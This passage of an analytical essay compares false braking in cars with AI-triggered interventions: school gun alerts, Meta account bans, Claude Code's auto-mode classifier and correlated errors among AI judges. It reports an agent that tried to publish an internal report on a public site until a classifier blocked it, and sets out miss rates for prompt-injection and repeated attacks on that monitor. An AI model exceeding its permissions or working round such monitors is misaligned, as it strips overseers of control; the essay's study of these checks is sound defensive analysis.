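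Waymo has some evidence for the opposite view. Its fifth-generation cars carry five lidars, six radars and 29 cameras. *Tesla LiDAR stance accelerates NHTSA investigation into FSD* (2026) reports that at a conference in August 2025, Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai showed two videos in which lidar detected pedestrians about to step into the road before the cameras did. The car stopped or steered clear both times. Waymo chose the two clips, which show that lidar can detect pedestrians first but not how often it does. They also concern lidar, not the cheaper radar that Tesla removed.

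NHTSA is also investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software can detect obstacles when glare or dust affects the cameras. The inquiry covers 3.2 million vehicles. In many of the crashes NHTSA analysed, the system lost sight of the vehicle ahead or never detected it, according to Car-Revs-Daily's *Tesla Autopilot Was So Good, Elon Musk Says He Removed LiDAR*. Glare and dust affect radar far less than cameras, so adding radar should help most in these conditions. It is unclear how many of the crashes radar would have prevented, because software often discards radar echoes from stationary objects.

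### What the Tesla complaints can show

NHTSA opened an inquiry into false braking in Teslas on 16 February 2022. Drivers said their cars had braked suddenly at highway speed with nothing in the lane ahead. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) reports 354 complaints over nine months, among an estimated 416,000 Model 3s and Model Ys from model years 2021 and 2022. By May 2022, the number of complaints had reached 758.

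The agency closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. By then it covered 695,000 cars, 1,182 complaints to NHTSA and 25,731 reports from Tesla. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) records no crashes and a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but adds that closing the inquiry is not a finding that no defect exists.

Two details suggest that the cameras caused the false braking. NHTSA found that some patterns in Tesla's data matched the switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. Many drivers also described sunny days with shadows on the road. Shadows can cause false detections by a camera but return no radar echo.

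The number of complaints is much weaker evidence, partly because it depends on publicity. In its closing document, NHTSA counts 99 complaints by the end of 2021 and 314 when the inquiry opened, although it announced 354 at the time. It also notes that complaints coincided with news coverage, the opening of the inquiry and a recall. That recall, for a similar problem, covered nearly 12,000 Teslas (Autoblog, 2022). Owners who read that other people's cars do the same thing are more likely to file a report. The count depends even more on where owners report the problem, since Tesla's own records contained about 22 times as many reports as NHTSA had received.

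Complaints later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026, although Tesla had not put the radar back. It had released two software updates aimed at false braking in February and March 2022. The drop suggests that better software can reduce false braking in a car that has only cameras. But complaints may also have fallen because some owners stopped using cruise control, grew used to the braking or saw no point in complaining again.

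The inquiry also lacked a suitable comparison group. It covered only two model years, and the complaint counts don't show how far people drove with the system on. Complaints about false braking also don't measure missed dangers, since a car whose automatic brakes never worked would produce no such complaints.

A much better test would compare false and missed interventions per mile in otherwise identical Teslas with and without radar. Tesla could have done this in 2021, when it had both kinds of car on the road. The closest thing in the public file is NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), in which the agency asks Tesla for the speed, duration and deceleration of 148 recorded slowdowns already classed as false. Nobody can calculate a rate from those recordings without knowing how many miles they cover.

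The agency's view of the danger looks reasonable for the typical case. Drivers usually described losing 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is an average deceleration of 3.4 m/s², about a third of the acceleration due to gravity. A following car that kept its speed would close the gap by about 7 metres in those two seconds, and by another 7 metres each second afterwards. A driver keeping a two-second distance at 70 mph has a gap of more than 60 metres, but someone following 10 metres behind would have very little time to react.

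### False braking in vehicles with radar

The Tesla inquiry concerned cruise control and driver assistance, which NHTSA treats as separate from AEB. The agency has also opened inquiries into false AEB activations in several vehicles that do have radar. The crash column below includes crashes reported to the manufacturers, and all of them are allegations.

| Vehicles | Number | Complaints to NHTSA | Complaints per 100,000 vehicles | Alleged crashes |
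|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y, 2021–22 | 695,000 | 1,182 | 170 | 0 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord, 2017–22 | 2,997,604 | 1,294 | 43 | 47 |
| Honda Insight and Passport, 2019–23 | 295,125 | 106 | 36 | 3 |
| Volkswagen Atlas, 2019 | 101,066 | 44 | 44 | 1 |
| Daimler trucks, 2017–22 | 250,000 | 32 | 13 | 24 |

Tesla has about four times the complaint rate of the other cars but no crashes. Emergency braking can be harder than the slowdowns Tesla drivers described, which may explain the other cars' crashes. Tesla's false braking also received far more publicity, which may explain its higher complaint rate. Neither column can therefore be used to rank the sensors, but the files do show that fitting a radar doesn't prevent false braking.

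Honda's case is the largest, covering nearly three million vehicles, according to TFLcar's *NHTSA Expands Probe Into Honda Phantom Braking Issue Affecting 3 Million Cars*. CBT News' *NHTSA investigates over 3 million Honda vehicles after 47 crashes reported* says that Honda's system uses both radar and cameras. Honda told the agency that some customers might not have understood the system and its limits. But according to NHTSA, many owners said dealers couldn't reproduce the braking or told them it was normal.

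On 24 July 2026, American Honda sent its dealers a bulletin, *Product Update* (2026), about some of the same cars. It says that "software programming issues" may cause unexpected deceleration in 2018–20 Accords and 2017–19 CR-Vs, so at least some of the owners seem to have understood their cars correctly. The remedy is a software update that takes about 20 minutes and leaves the sensors unchanged.

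Honda gave the same explanation for the Insight and Passport, and Volkswagen gave it for the Atlas. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) counts 475 Insight and Passport vehicles with relevant reports. If dealers are right that the braking is normal operation, a diagnostic test won't find a broken part.

The Atlas figures also show how much false braking can vary within one model. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) counts 264 vehicles with reports across model years 2018 and 2019. The agency then narrowed the inquiry to 2019, which accounted for 187 of those vehicles and, it said, had the highest rate among comparable Volkswagens. The rate of vehicles with reports works out at 185 per 100,000 for 2019 and about 139 for 2018.

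Daimler's trucks had the most serious reported outcomes. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) lists 347 trucks with reports that may relate to the defect. These reports include 24 crashes, 13 incidents with alleged injuries and one with a fatality, although the table that lists the fatal incident also gives the number of deaths as zero. About 7% of the reports involve a crash, compared with less than 1% for the Honda Insight and Passport. Heavy trucks that brake without warning may be more dangerous to the traffic behind them, or truck drivers may mostly report serious events. Daimler said the vast majority of false activations are very short and slow the truck by 5 mph.

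This inquiry offers the best comparison in the files because Daimler sold the same trucks with different braking systems. NHTSA found similar failure rates for three versions of Daimler's own system, Detroit Assurance, but a significantly lower rate of claims for Wabco's OnGuard on the same models and years. Both makers' systems use radar, so the difference must come from something else, perhaps the software, how readily each system brakes, or which fleets chose which system. A system that brakes less readily may also miss more real dangers, which the claims don't measure.

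### The US braking standard

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024, would require better AEB on every new car in the United States and includes a limited test for false braking. Most carmakers would have until 1 September 2029 to comply. Cars would have to brake for an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 mph and with a pedestrian at up to 45 mph. In track tests, they would have to avoid touching a vehicle ahead at up to 50 mph without help from the driver, or up to 62 mph if the driver also brakes. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* estimates that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year.

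Two further tests check that the car does not brake when it shouldn't. In one, it drives over a steel plate in the road, and in the other, it drives between two parked cars. Both tests take place at 50 mph, and automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g to any braking by the driver. A typical slowdown from the Tesla complaints, at about 0.34 g, would exceed that limit.

These tests are easy to pass. A car that brakes falsely at one steel plate in a hundred would pass a single run 99% of the time. Neither test includes a bridge, an overhead sign or a shadow. NHTSA considered having carmakers document their safety process or store data on activations instead, but kept the track tests. Stored data would have been especially useful, because NHTSA could have counted actual braking events instead of relying on complaints.

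Carmakers argued that the standard would increase false braking and cause rear-end collisions, because cars would have to brake much earlier than drivers expect. In January 2025 their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued to have the rule repealed, as it announced in *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025).

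Their argument has a sound physical basis. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At its original speed it would cover that distance in v/2a seconds, so to avoid a stationary car it must start braking at least that long before the predicted collision. With a = 8 m/s², that is 0.7 seconds at 25 mph and 1.4 seconds at 50 mph. Swerving 2 metres sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds at either speed.

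At 25 mph, the limit of carmakers' earlier voluntary commitment, the software can wait to brake until the driver can no longer steer around the obstacle. At 50 mph it has to brake about half a second before that point, when an attentive driver may be about to change lanes. Some of this braking will be unnecessary even with perfect sensors, and adding or removing radar won't change that, because the software has no information about the driver's intention.

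NHTSA based its case for the standard on its track tests, in which many cars from model years 2019 and 2020 repeatedly avoided the vehicle or pedestrian dummy at speeds above those in its existing test procedures. In November 2024, NHTSA made small corrections to the rule and refused the carmakers' other requests (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The track results show that cars can stop in time, but they don't address the carmakers' worry about false braking, because a car that brakes too readily could still pass every collision test.

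The agency has since become less confident. On 24 November 2026 it proposed moving the deadline to 1 September 2031, or a year later for small manufacturers. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, says in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 cars still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The proposal is not yet final. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called it "an unnecessary delay".

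If NHTSA's estimate of 362 lives saved a year is right, two model years without the improvement would eventually lead to about 700 more deaths. That is an upper limit, because carmakers will improve many of those cars anyway. False braking would have to become far more deadly than it now appears to outweigh the benefit of the improvement. The five inquiries in the table cover over four million vehicles and list one fatal incident in total, although such reports are incomplete and provide little evidence about cars tuned to brake earlier. NHTSA is now asking carmakers and the public for data on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking. Comments are due within 60 days of the proposal's publication.

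## Automatic actions that rest on one AI signal

A car's automatic braking system can mistake a shadow for an obstacle and brake. AI models can now trigger actions against people in a similar way, such as a call to the police, an account ban or a stopped payment. A false alarm then harms somebody who did nothing wrong.

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, need a different kind of check. When an agent proposes an action, such as deleting a file, the check allows or blocks it. The block is the intervention, so a false intervention stops harmless work and a missed one lets a damaging action through.

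With two checks, "both must agree" can therefore mean opposite things. If both must agree before the police are called, the rule is 2oo2 and false calls become rare. If both must approve an agent's action, either one can block it, which is the 1oo2 rule. If both must object before the action is blocked, the rule is 2oo2 again. With the earlier values, a detection rate h of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate f of 0.01, independent checks give these results:

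| What requires both checks to agree | Dangers caught | Harmless cases stopped or acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Calling the police | h² = 90.25% | f² = 0.01% |
| Letting an agent's action go ahead | 1 − (1 − h)² = 99.75% | 1 − (1 − f)² = 1.99% |
| Blocking an agent's action | h² = 90.25% | f² = 0.01% |

An agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions in a session would be wrongly blocked about 20 times if both checks had to approve each action. Requiring both to object before blocking would reduce that to one false block in every ten such sessions, but would let dangerous actions through 39 times as often. A sensible starting point is to require both checks to agree before whichever is harder to undo, the action or the intervention. That favours two approvals before an agent deletes a database. It gives no clear answer for a possible gunman, because a wrong decision either way could kill someone.

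### A bag of crisps at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, while he and his friends waited for a ride home. A gun detector from the security company Omnilert flagged him while searching the school district's camera images for objects that look like firearms. Police arrived with guns drawn. According to the students' lawsuit, officers handcuffed and searched four teenagers (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*).

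Several people had looked at the alert before then. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025), and the account of the review by Omnilert's staff comes from Matthews.

| Time | Who handled the alert | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's software and monitoring staff | Sent it to school and police officials |
| 7:05–7:06 | The district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a police department schools facilitator | Cancelled it |
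| 7:17 | The school's principal | Reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first police officer | Arrived at the school |

The responsible officials made the correct decision within two minutes, and one of them worked with the police department. Under the district's procedure, their decision should have ended the matter. But the district also sent alerts to other staff "for awareness", and The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reports that 15 people received this one.

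The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The cancellation arrived as another text message, which the principal noticed only after the police had cleared the school grounds. Maryland's inspector general for education found that a user who was zooming in on a phone could overlook the cancellation.

Any one of the 15 people who received an alert could start a police response alone, even though the procedure required the software, Omnilert's staff and the district's reviewers to agree before anyone called the police. The district has received thousands of alerts since 2023, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of somebody passing on a cancelled alert would lead to several unnecessary police responses.

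The cancellation was only a message, like AOA DISAGREE on the 737 MAX. The cancelled alert stayed on people's phones, and they could still act on it.

The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training staff twice a year. In the Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert Litigation*, the students' lawyers propose sending cancellations automatically into the police dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending officers. This seems better than relying on training, because dispatch was the one step the response had to go through no matter who made the call.

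The software's score was also a poor guide. According to the lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability that a firearm was present. The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded required a call to the police. Together, these figures imply that fewer than one in 2,500 of the original flags required such a call. The rest weren't all errors, since some involved replica weapons or objects worth a closer look. But if the software often gives scores of 90%, such a score can't mean a nine-in-ten chance of a real threat.

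Calling the police can be reasonable even when the probability of a gunman is low. At 1%, acting is the better choice under the earlier formula if missing a gunman is more than 99 times as harmful as a false armed response, which is easy to believe. The Kenwood response was unreasonable because three officials had already examined the images and found no threat. Their review took two minutes and lowered the probability far below 1%.

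The police officers were a final check, but they had been told of a suspicious person with a weapon before they reached the students. Body-camera footage shows them doubting the alert, according to WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*. By then, they had confronted the teenagers with guns drawn.

### Account bans and appeals

An account ban usually takes effect before anyone outside the company can object, so the second opinion comes from an appeal. A wrongful ban becomes permanent only if the appeal reviewer also makes a mistake. If 1% of bans are wrongful and reviewers uphold one in five of those, 0.2% of all bans are both wrongful and permanent. The other wrongly banned users lose access until their appeals succeed.

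Camille Hanson and her husband teach English through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta, which owns both platforms, marked the accounts for deletion, saying they had broken its rules on fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another. 凤凰网's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times investigation, describes this as an AI error and says Meta increasingly uses AI both to ban accounts and to decide appeals.

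Meta disputes that people would do better. Its spokesman said that its new AI tools make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. He said older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. The 13% figure doesn't separate wrongful bans from missed violations, so it can't show whether fewer innocent people lose their accounts. It also doesn't measure how well the tools handle appeals, which are likely to be harder than average.

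In July 2025, Meta said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children. If even 1% of those removals were wrong, Meta falsely accused more than 6,000 people of something close to child abuse.

Human review does not reliably correct such mistakes. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes a former teacher, called Ryan in the article, whom Instagram banned in May 2025 under its child-exploitation rules. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and upheld the ban. Instagram restored the account at the end of July and apologised, then banned him again hours after the BBC asked Meta about him. Omnilert's human reviewers had likewise forwarded the Kenwood alert. Human review adds little if the reviewer looks at the case only briefly or sees too little of the context.

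An appeal can also come too late. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, during a national day of action. The account was down for about 90 minutes at the height of the events, according to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. If the first explanation was right, the system wrongly treated unusual data as invalid when they mattered most, as the 60-knot rule did on Air France 447.

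Wallace also reports that by June 2026, large language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests. But during Brazil's presidential election that autumn, Meta told the electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Meta can evidently provide fast human review, but doing so for every user would cost far more.

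The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, recommends in *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* that users be able to explain their appeals in writing and that companies prioritize human review in edge cases. A written explanation gives the reviewer evidence that the original decision lacked. Hanson, for example, could have explained what her business did.

### Two-stage checks on a coding agent

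Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. By default, it originally asked the user to approve every file change and command. Since August 2026, new sessions on most of its plans have started in auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews the agent's actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case from the company's own work in which the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt.

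BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* describes the classifier's two stages. A fast, lightweight filter first checks the action and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, a slower model reasons through the case and makes the final decision, so an action is blocked only when both stages flag it. Otherwise, the action goes ahead without the second check.

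gu-log (2026) summarises the error rates that Anthropic published in March 2026:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions: falsely blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears about 95% of the harmless actions that the filter flags, but also about 11% of the flagged actions that went too far. Even a perfect second stage couldn't catch the 6.6% of such actions that the filter misses, so the filter has to be oversensitive. Its false alarms mostly just use extra computing time, and it flags fewer than one in ten harmless actions, so the second stage, which needs more computation, rarely has to run. The combined miss rate of 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 examples. The true rate could be anywhere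 from about 9% to 30%.

The value of the second stage depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous. In a million actions, the second stage prevents about 81,000 false blocks and lets through about 10 more dangerous actions. It is therefore worth using unless missing a dangerous action does more harm than about 7,800 false blocks. If each false block wastes a minute of a developer's time, 7,800 of them waste 130 hours.

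Losing a production database could easily cost more than that. For such cases, fixed rules are a better safeguard. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode applies a user's deny rules before the classifier sees an action, so a mistake by the classifier can't override them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The 81,000 false blocks could also lead people to switch the protection off, as many had already done with manual approval. Users approved 97% of the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped all permission checks.

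Anthropic compared the classifier with human approval in a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers also became less careful, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

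In the published counts, the testers caught only six commands that auto mode allowed. Combining the two would therefore catch 943 commands if a flag from either were enough, and 137 if both had to flag the command.

| Rule for blocking | Dangerous commands blocked, of 1,053 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tester alone | 143 | 13.6% |
| Auto mode alone | 937 | 89.0% |
| Either one objects | 943 | 89.6% |
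| Both object | 137 | 13.0% |

Asking a person to approve every action as well would therefore have raised the detection rate by only 0.6 percentage points, and letting that person overrule the classifier would have lowered it sharply. The testers were not working on their own projects, and developers may take more care with code they could lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Still, the gap between the testers and the classifier is so large that neither point seems likely to reverse it.

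Auto mode returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, independent errors would block all three actions in about one of every 16 million sets of three harmless actions. Three blocks in a row therefore suggest that the agent keeps attempting something dangerous or that the classifier keeps misunderstanding the same task. A person can often tell which, but the study gives reason to doubt that they will look closely enough. Still, a rare prompt after several blocks should get more attention than one of many routine prompts.

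### Where the comparison with aircraft holds

The aircraft designs depend on sensors failing independently, but AI models may not err independently. The designs also assume that there is a true value to measure, that doing nothing is safe, that there is time to confirm a reading, and that faults are accidental. Unlike the redesigned MCAS, the AI cases do not meet all four of these additional conditions.

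| Premise | MCAS | School gun alert | Account ban | Coding agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true value can be measured | Yes | Yes, with a clear view | Often not | Partly |
| Doing nothing is safe | Yes | No | Depends on the violation | Usually |
| There is time to confirm | Yes, briefly | A few minutes at most | Usually | Usually |
| Faults are accidental | Yes | Not always | Not always | Not always |

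A mechanic can check an angle-of-attack vane against a true value by turning it to a known position. Whether Allen was holding a gun also had a definite answer. But whether an account is deceptive can depend on how a reviewer interprets the rules, which also change. Meta amended its child-exploitation policy three times in the summer of 2025. Two reviewers who disagree may both have understood the facts correctly, so their disagreement is weaker evidence of error than a 20° gap between two vanes.

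It is hard to tell what a coding agent's user meant to allow. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of 128 scenarios, which varied how clearly the user had worded the request and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's permission (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones (20%), compared with Anthropic's figures of 17% and 0.4%. Some of the misses may reflect a different reading of the request, because the scenarios were deliberately ambiguous and another Claude model judged the actions, with human verification. But real requests are often vague too, and Anthropic's lower figures probably don't apply to them.

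Some of the relevant facts can be checked, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Anthropic now gives the classifier these facts, which serve as plausibility checks on the proposed action.

A comparison monitor can switch MCAS off because the aircraft flies safely without it. A school can't assume that doing nothing is safe. In January 2025, a student shot and killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante at Antioch High School in Nashville, which also used Omnilert. A lawsuit alleges that the system was running but failed to identify the handgun before the shooting started. Requiring more agreement before an alert would reduce incidents like the one at Kenwood but make misses like the one alleged at Antioch more likely.

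Suspected spam accounts and accounts that are grooming children need different confirmation rules, because leaving a suspected spam account online for another day does little harm, while leaving a grooming account online could do a great deal. Blocking a coding agent's command usually leaves everything as it was. But some tasks, such as moving a database, are unsafe to leave half finished, so the check should cover the whole plan before the agent starts.

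The review at Kenwood took two minutes, and the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's report. If cancellations went to dispatch, a dispatcher could have sent officers at 7:04 and recalled them at 7:06, before they reached the students. That would remove most of the delay in a real emergency, and the review could still stop the response to a false alarm.

Most account bans are less urgent. Meta could limit what a suspected account can do while somebody reviews it, which would have left the Hansons' business intact. A coding agent can wait seconds or even hours without causing an accident, so confirmation mainly takes up the user's time.

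When ice freezes two vanes, the angle at which they stick is accidental, whereas people deliberately look for a system's weaknesses. Someone bringing a gun into a school will probably hide it from the cameras, and fraudsters have every reason to learn which accounts Meta's systems leave alone. Attackers can also get in through an automated system meant to help users. In May 2026, hackers used a flaw in Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts, according to 凤凰网.

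The miss rate for a single attempt understates the risk from an attacker who can try repeatedly. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks, and after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts, each with a 7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 52%. Handing control to the user after three consecutive blocks reduces this to about 20%. Aircraft designers rarely need this calculation because a failed sensor doesn't adjust its readings to get past a check.

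Coding agents also read web pages and files in which an attacker may have hidden instructions, a technique called prompt injection. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its recent models in auto mode. This is little evidence that the classifier works, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded when the models ran without it. The testers had also optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, whereas a determined attacker would optimise them against the current one.

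## Whether several AI models count as independent checks

If one AI model is too unreliable to trigger an intervention alone, a designer can ask several and follow the majority, as an aircraft does with three angle-of-attack vanes. This works only if the models make different mistakes, and they may not, because AI companies train their models on much of the same text with similar methods. Near Perpignan, two vanes that froze together outvoted a correct one. Knight and Leveson's separately written programs also failed together far more often than independent programs would have.

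### Three judges, each wrong 10% of the time

An AI judge is a model that checks or rates something, often another model's output. To measure how far two judges share their mistakes, write 1 for each case a judge gets wrong and 0 for each case it gets right. The error correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two judges' lists. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same cases. If both have an error rate e and their correlation is ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

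e² + ρe(1 − e).

With e = 10% and ρ = 0.5, that is 5.5%, compared with 1% for independent judges.

In this table, three such judges vote. In the middle row, some shared feature makes all three give the same verdict in half of all cases, and they err independently in the other half.

| Relation between errors | Error correlation | All three wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.1% | 2.8% |
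| Shared in half of all cases | 0.5 | 5% | 6.4% |
| Identical | 1 | 10% | 10% |

The correlation alone doesn't determine how often the majority is wrong. Suppose no judge is ever wrong alone, each of the three pairs is wrong together in 4.5% of cases while the third judge is right, and all three are wrong in 1%. Each judge still errs 10% of the time and the correlation is still 0.5, but the majority is wrong in 14.5% of cases, more often than any single judge.

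### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

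Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. A mistake in the answer key would also make models that answered correctly appear to share an error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined this possibility for 15 small models estimating quantities. An audit flagged 5.5% of the key's answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

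Using models from different companies helped only a little. On the first leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. Accuracy mattered more, as two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often. One Google model and one Writer model gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

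Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure called CAPA, which corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If two models are each right on 90% of yes/no questions and their errors are independent, they should agree on about 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the questions. The similarity score divides their agreement above 82% by the maximum possible, 18 percentage points. If they agree on 91%, the score is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each answer. Across 130 models, more accurate models made more similar errors, even among models from different developers.

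Similarity also biases AI models when they judge other models' answers. A judge that shares a misconception will mark the resulting wrong answer as correct. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

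*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) isolated the effect of a shared model family by having different judges rate the same candidates. Judges from four families favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. An AI reviewer may therefore be most lenient towards an agent built on a related model, which is common when one company supplies both.

### What a panel of judges is worth

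Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average error correlation was 0.39. To express this as a number of independent judges, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of judges. For nine judges, this gives 2.2 effective votes. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

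All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The majority was right on 72.0% of all questions, about the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. The best single judge beat the majority on two similar datasets, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

Larger panels have hardly helped. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026), 32 judges supplied only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes on questions of the same type. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports 2.5 to 3.6 for 17 models that answer questions about images. Using different prompts doesn't make the errors more independent either. Rewording Kohli's prompt left the result almost unchanged, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

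The newest models tested share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At those rates, a second judge's agreement lowers the chance that a verdict is wrong from 8% to about 5%, whereas an independent judge's agreement would lower it to below 1%.

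The loss could be larger still for automatic interventions. Suppose the same correlation applies to two models deciding whether to call the police, each with the 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate used earlier. Both would raise a false alarm in 0.56% of harmless situations, compared with 0.01% if they were independent. Requiring them to agree would therefore cut false interventions by less than half instead of a hundredfold. With one real danger in 10,000 situations, under 2% of the interventions would be responses to real danger, compared with 47% for independent models. The correlation comes from models judging ordinary answers, so it could be higher or lower for rare false alarms, but a designer who assumes it is zero needs evidence.

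By contrast, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini. With 62 questions, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.36, which is still below the 0.60 Kohli measured between a Claude and a Gemini model. The task and the measure of error differed, so both results may be right. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes research claiming that models give nearly identical answers to open-ended requests, but it concerns how similar the texts are, not whether models get the same factual questions wrong.

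A count of effective votes can also mislead. Hossain and colleagues altered an answer key so that one group of judges was wrong together on up to a fifth of the cases. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent even though its majority vote had become less reliable. In a second dataset of 300 pairs, the majority vote of the three newest models was right 68% of the time, although the models averaged 71% individually. As in the worked example, pairs of wrong judges outvoted a correct third.

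### Tasks on which panels do better

The best results for panels come from mathematics. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), Liu had one model write twelve solutions to each problem and compared ways of choosing among them. The model's own most common answer was correct on 65.4% of 674 olympiad problems, while the answer that several different models reached independently was correct on 72.6%. Having a single model score the solutions did worst, at 62.2%.

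The models in this panel solved each problem themselves instead of judging somebody else's solution. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so even when most of the panel is wrong, the wrong answers usually differ and don't form a majority. In the middle case of the worked example, all three judges are wrong 5% of the time. If each wrong judge has a 30% chance of giving the most popular wrong answer, all three give it in only 0.3³ × 5% = 0.14% of cases. A yes/no question, such as whether to brake, ban an account or block a command, has only one wrong answer, so all three give it in the full 5% of cases.

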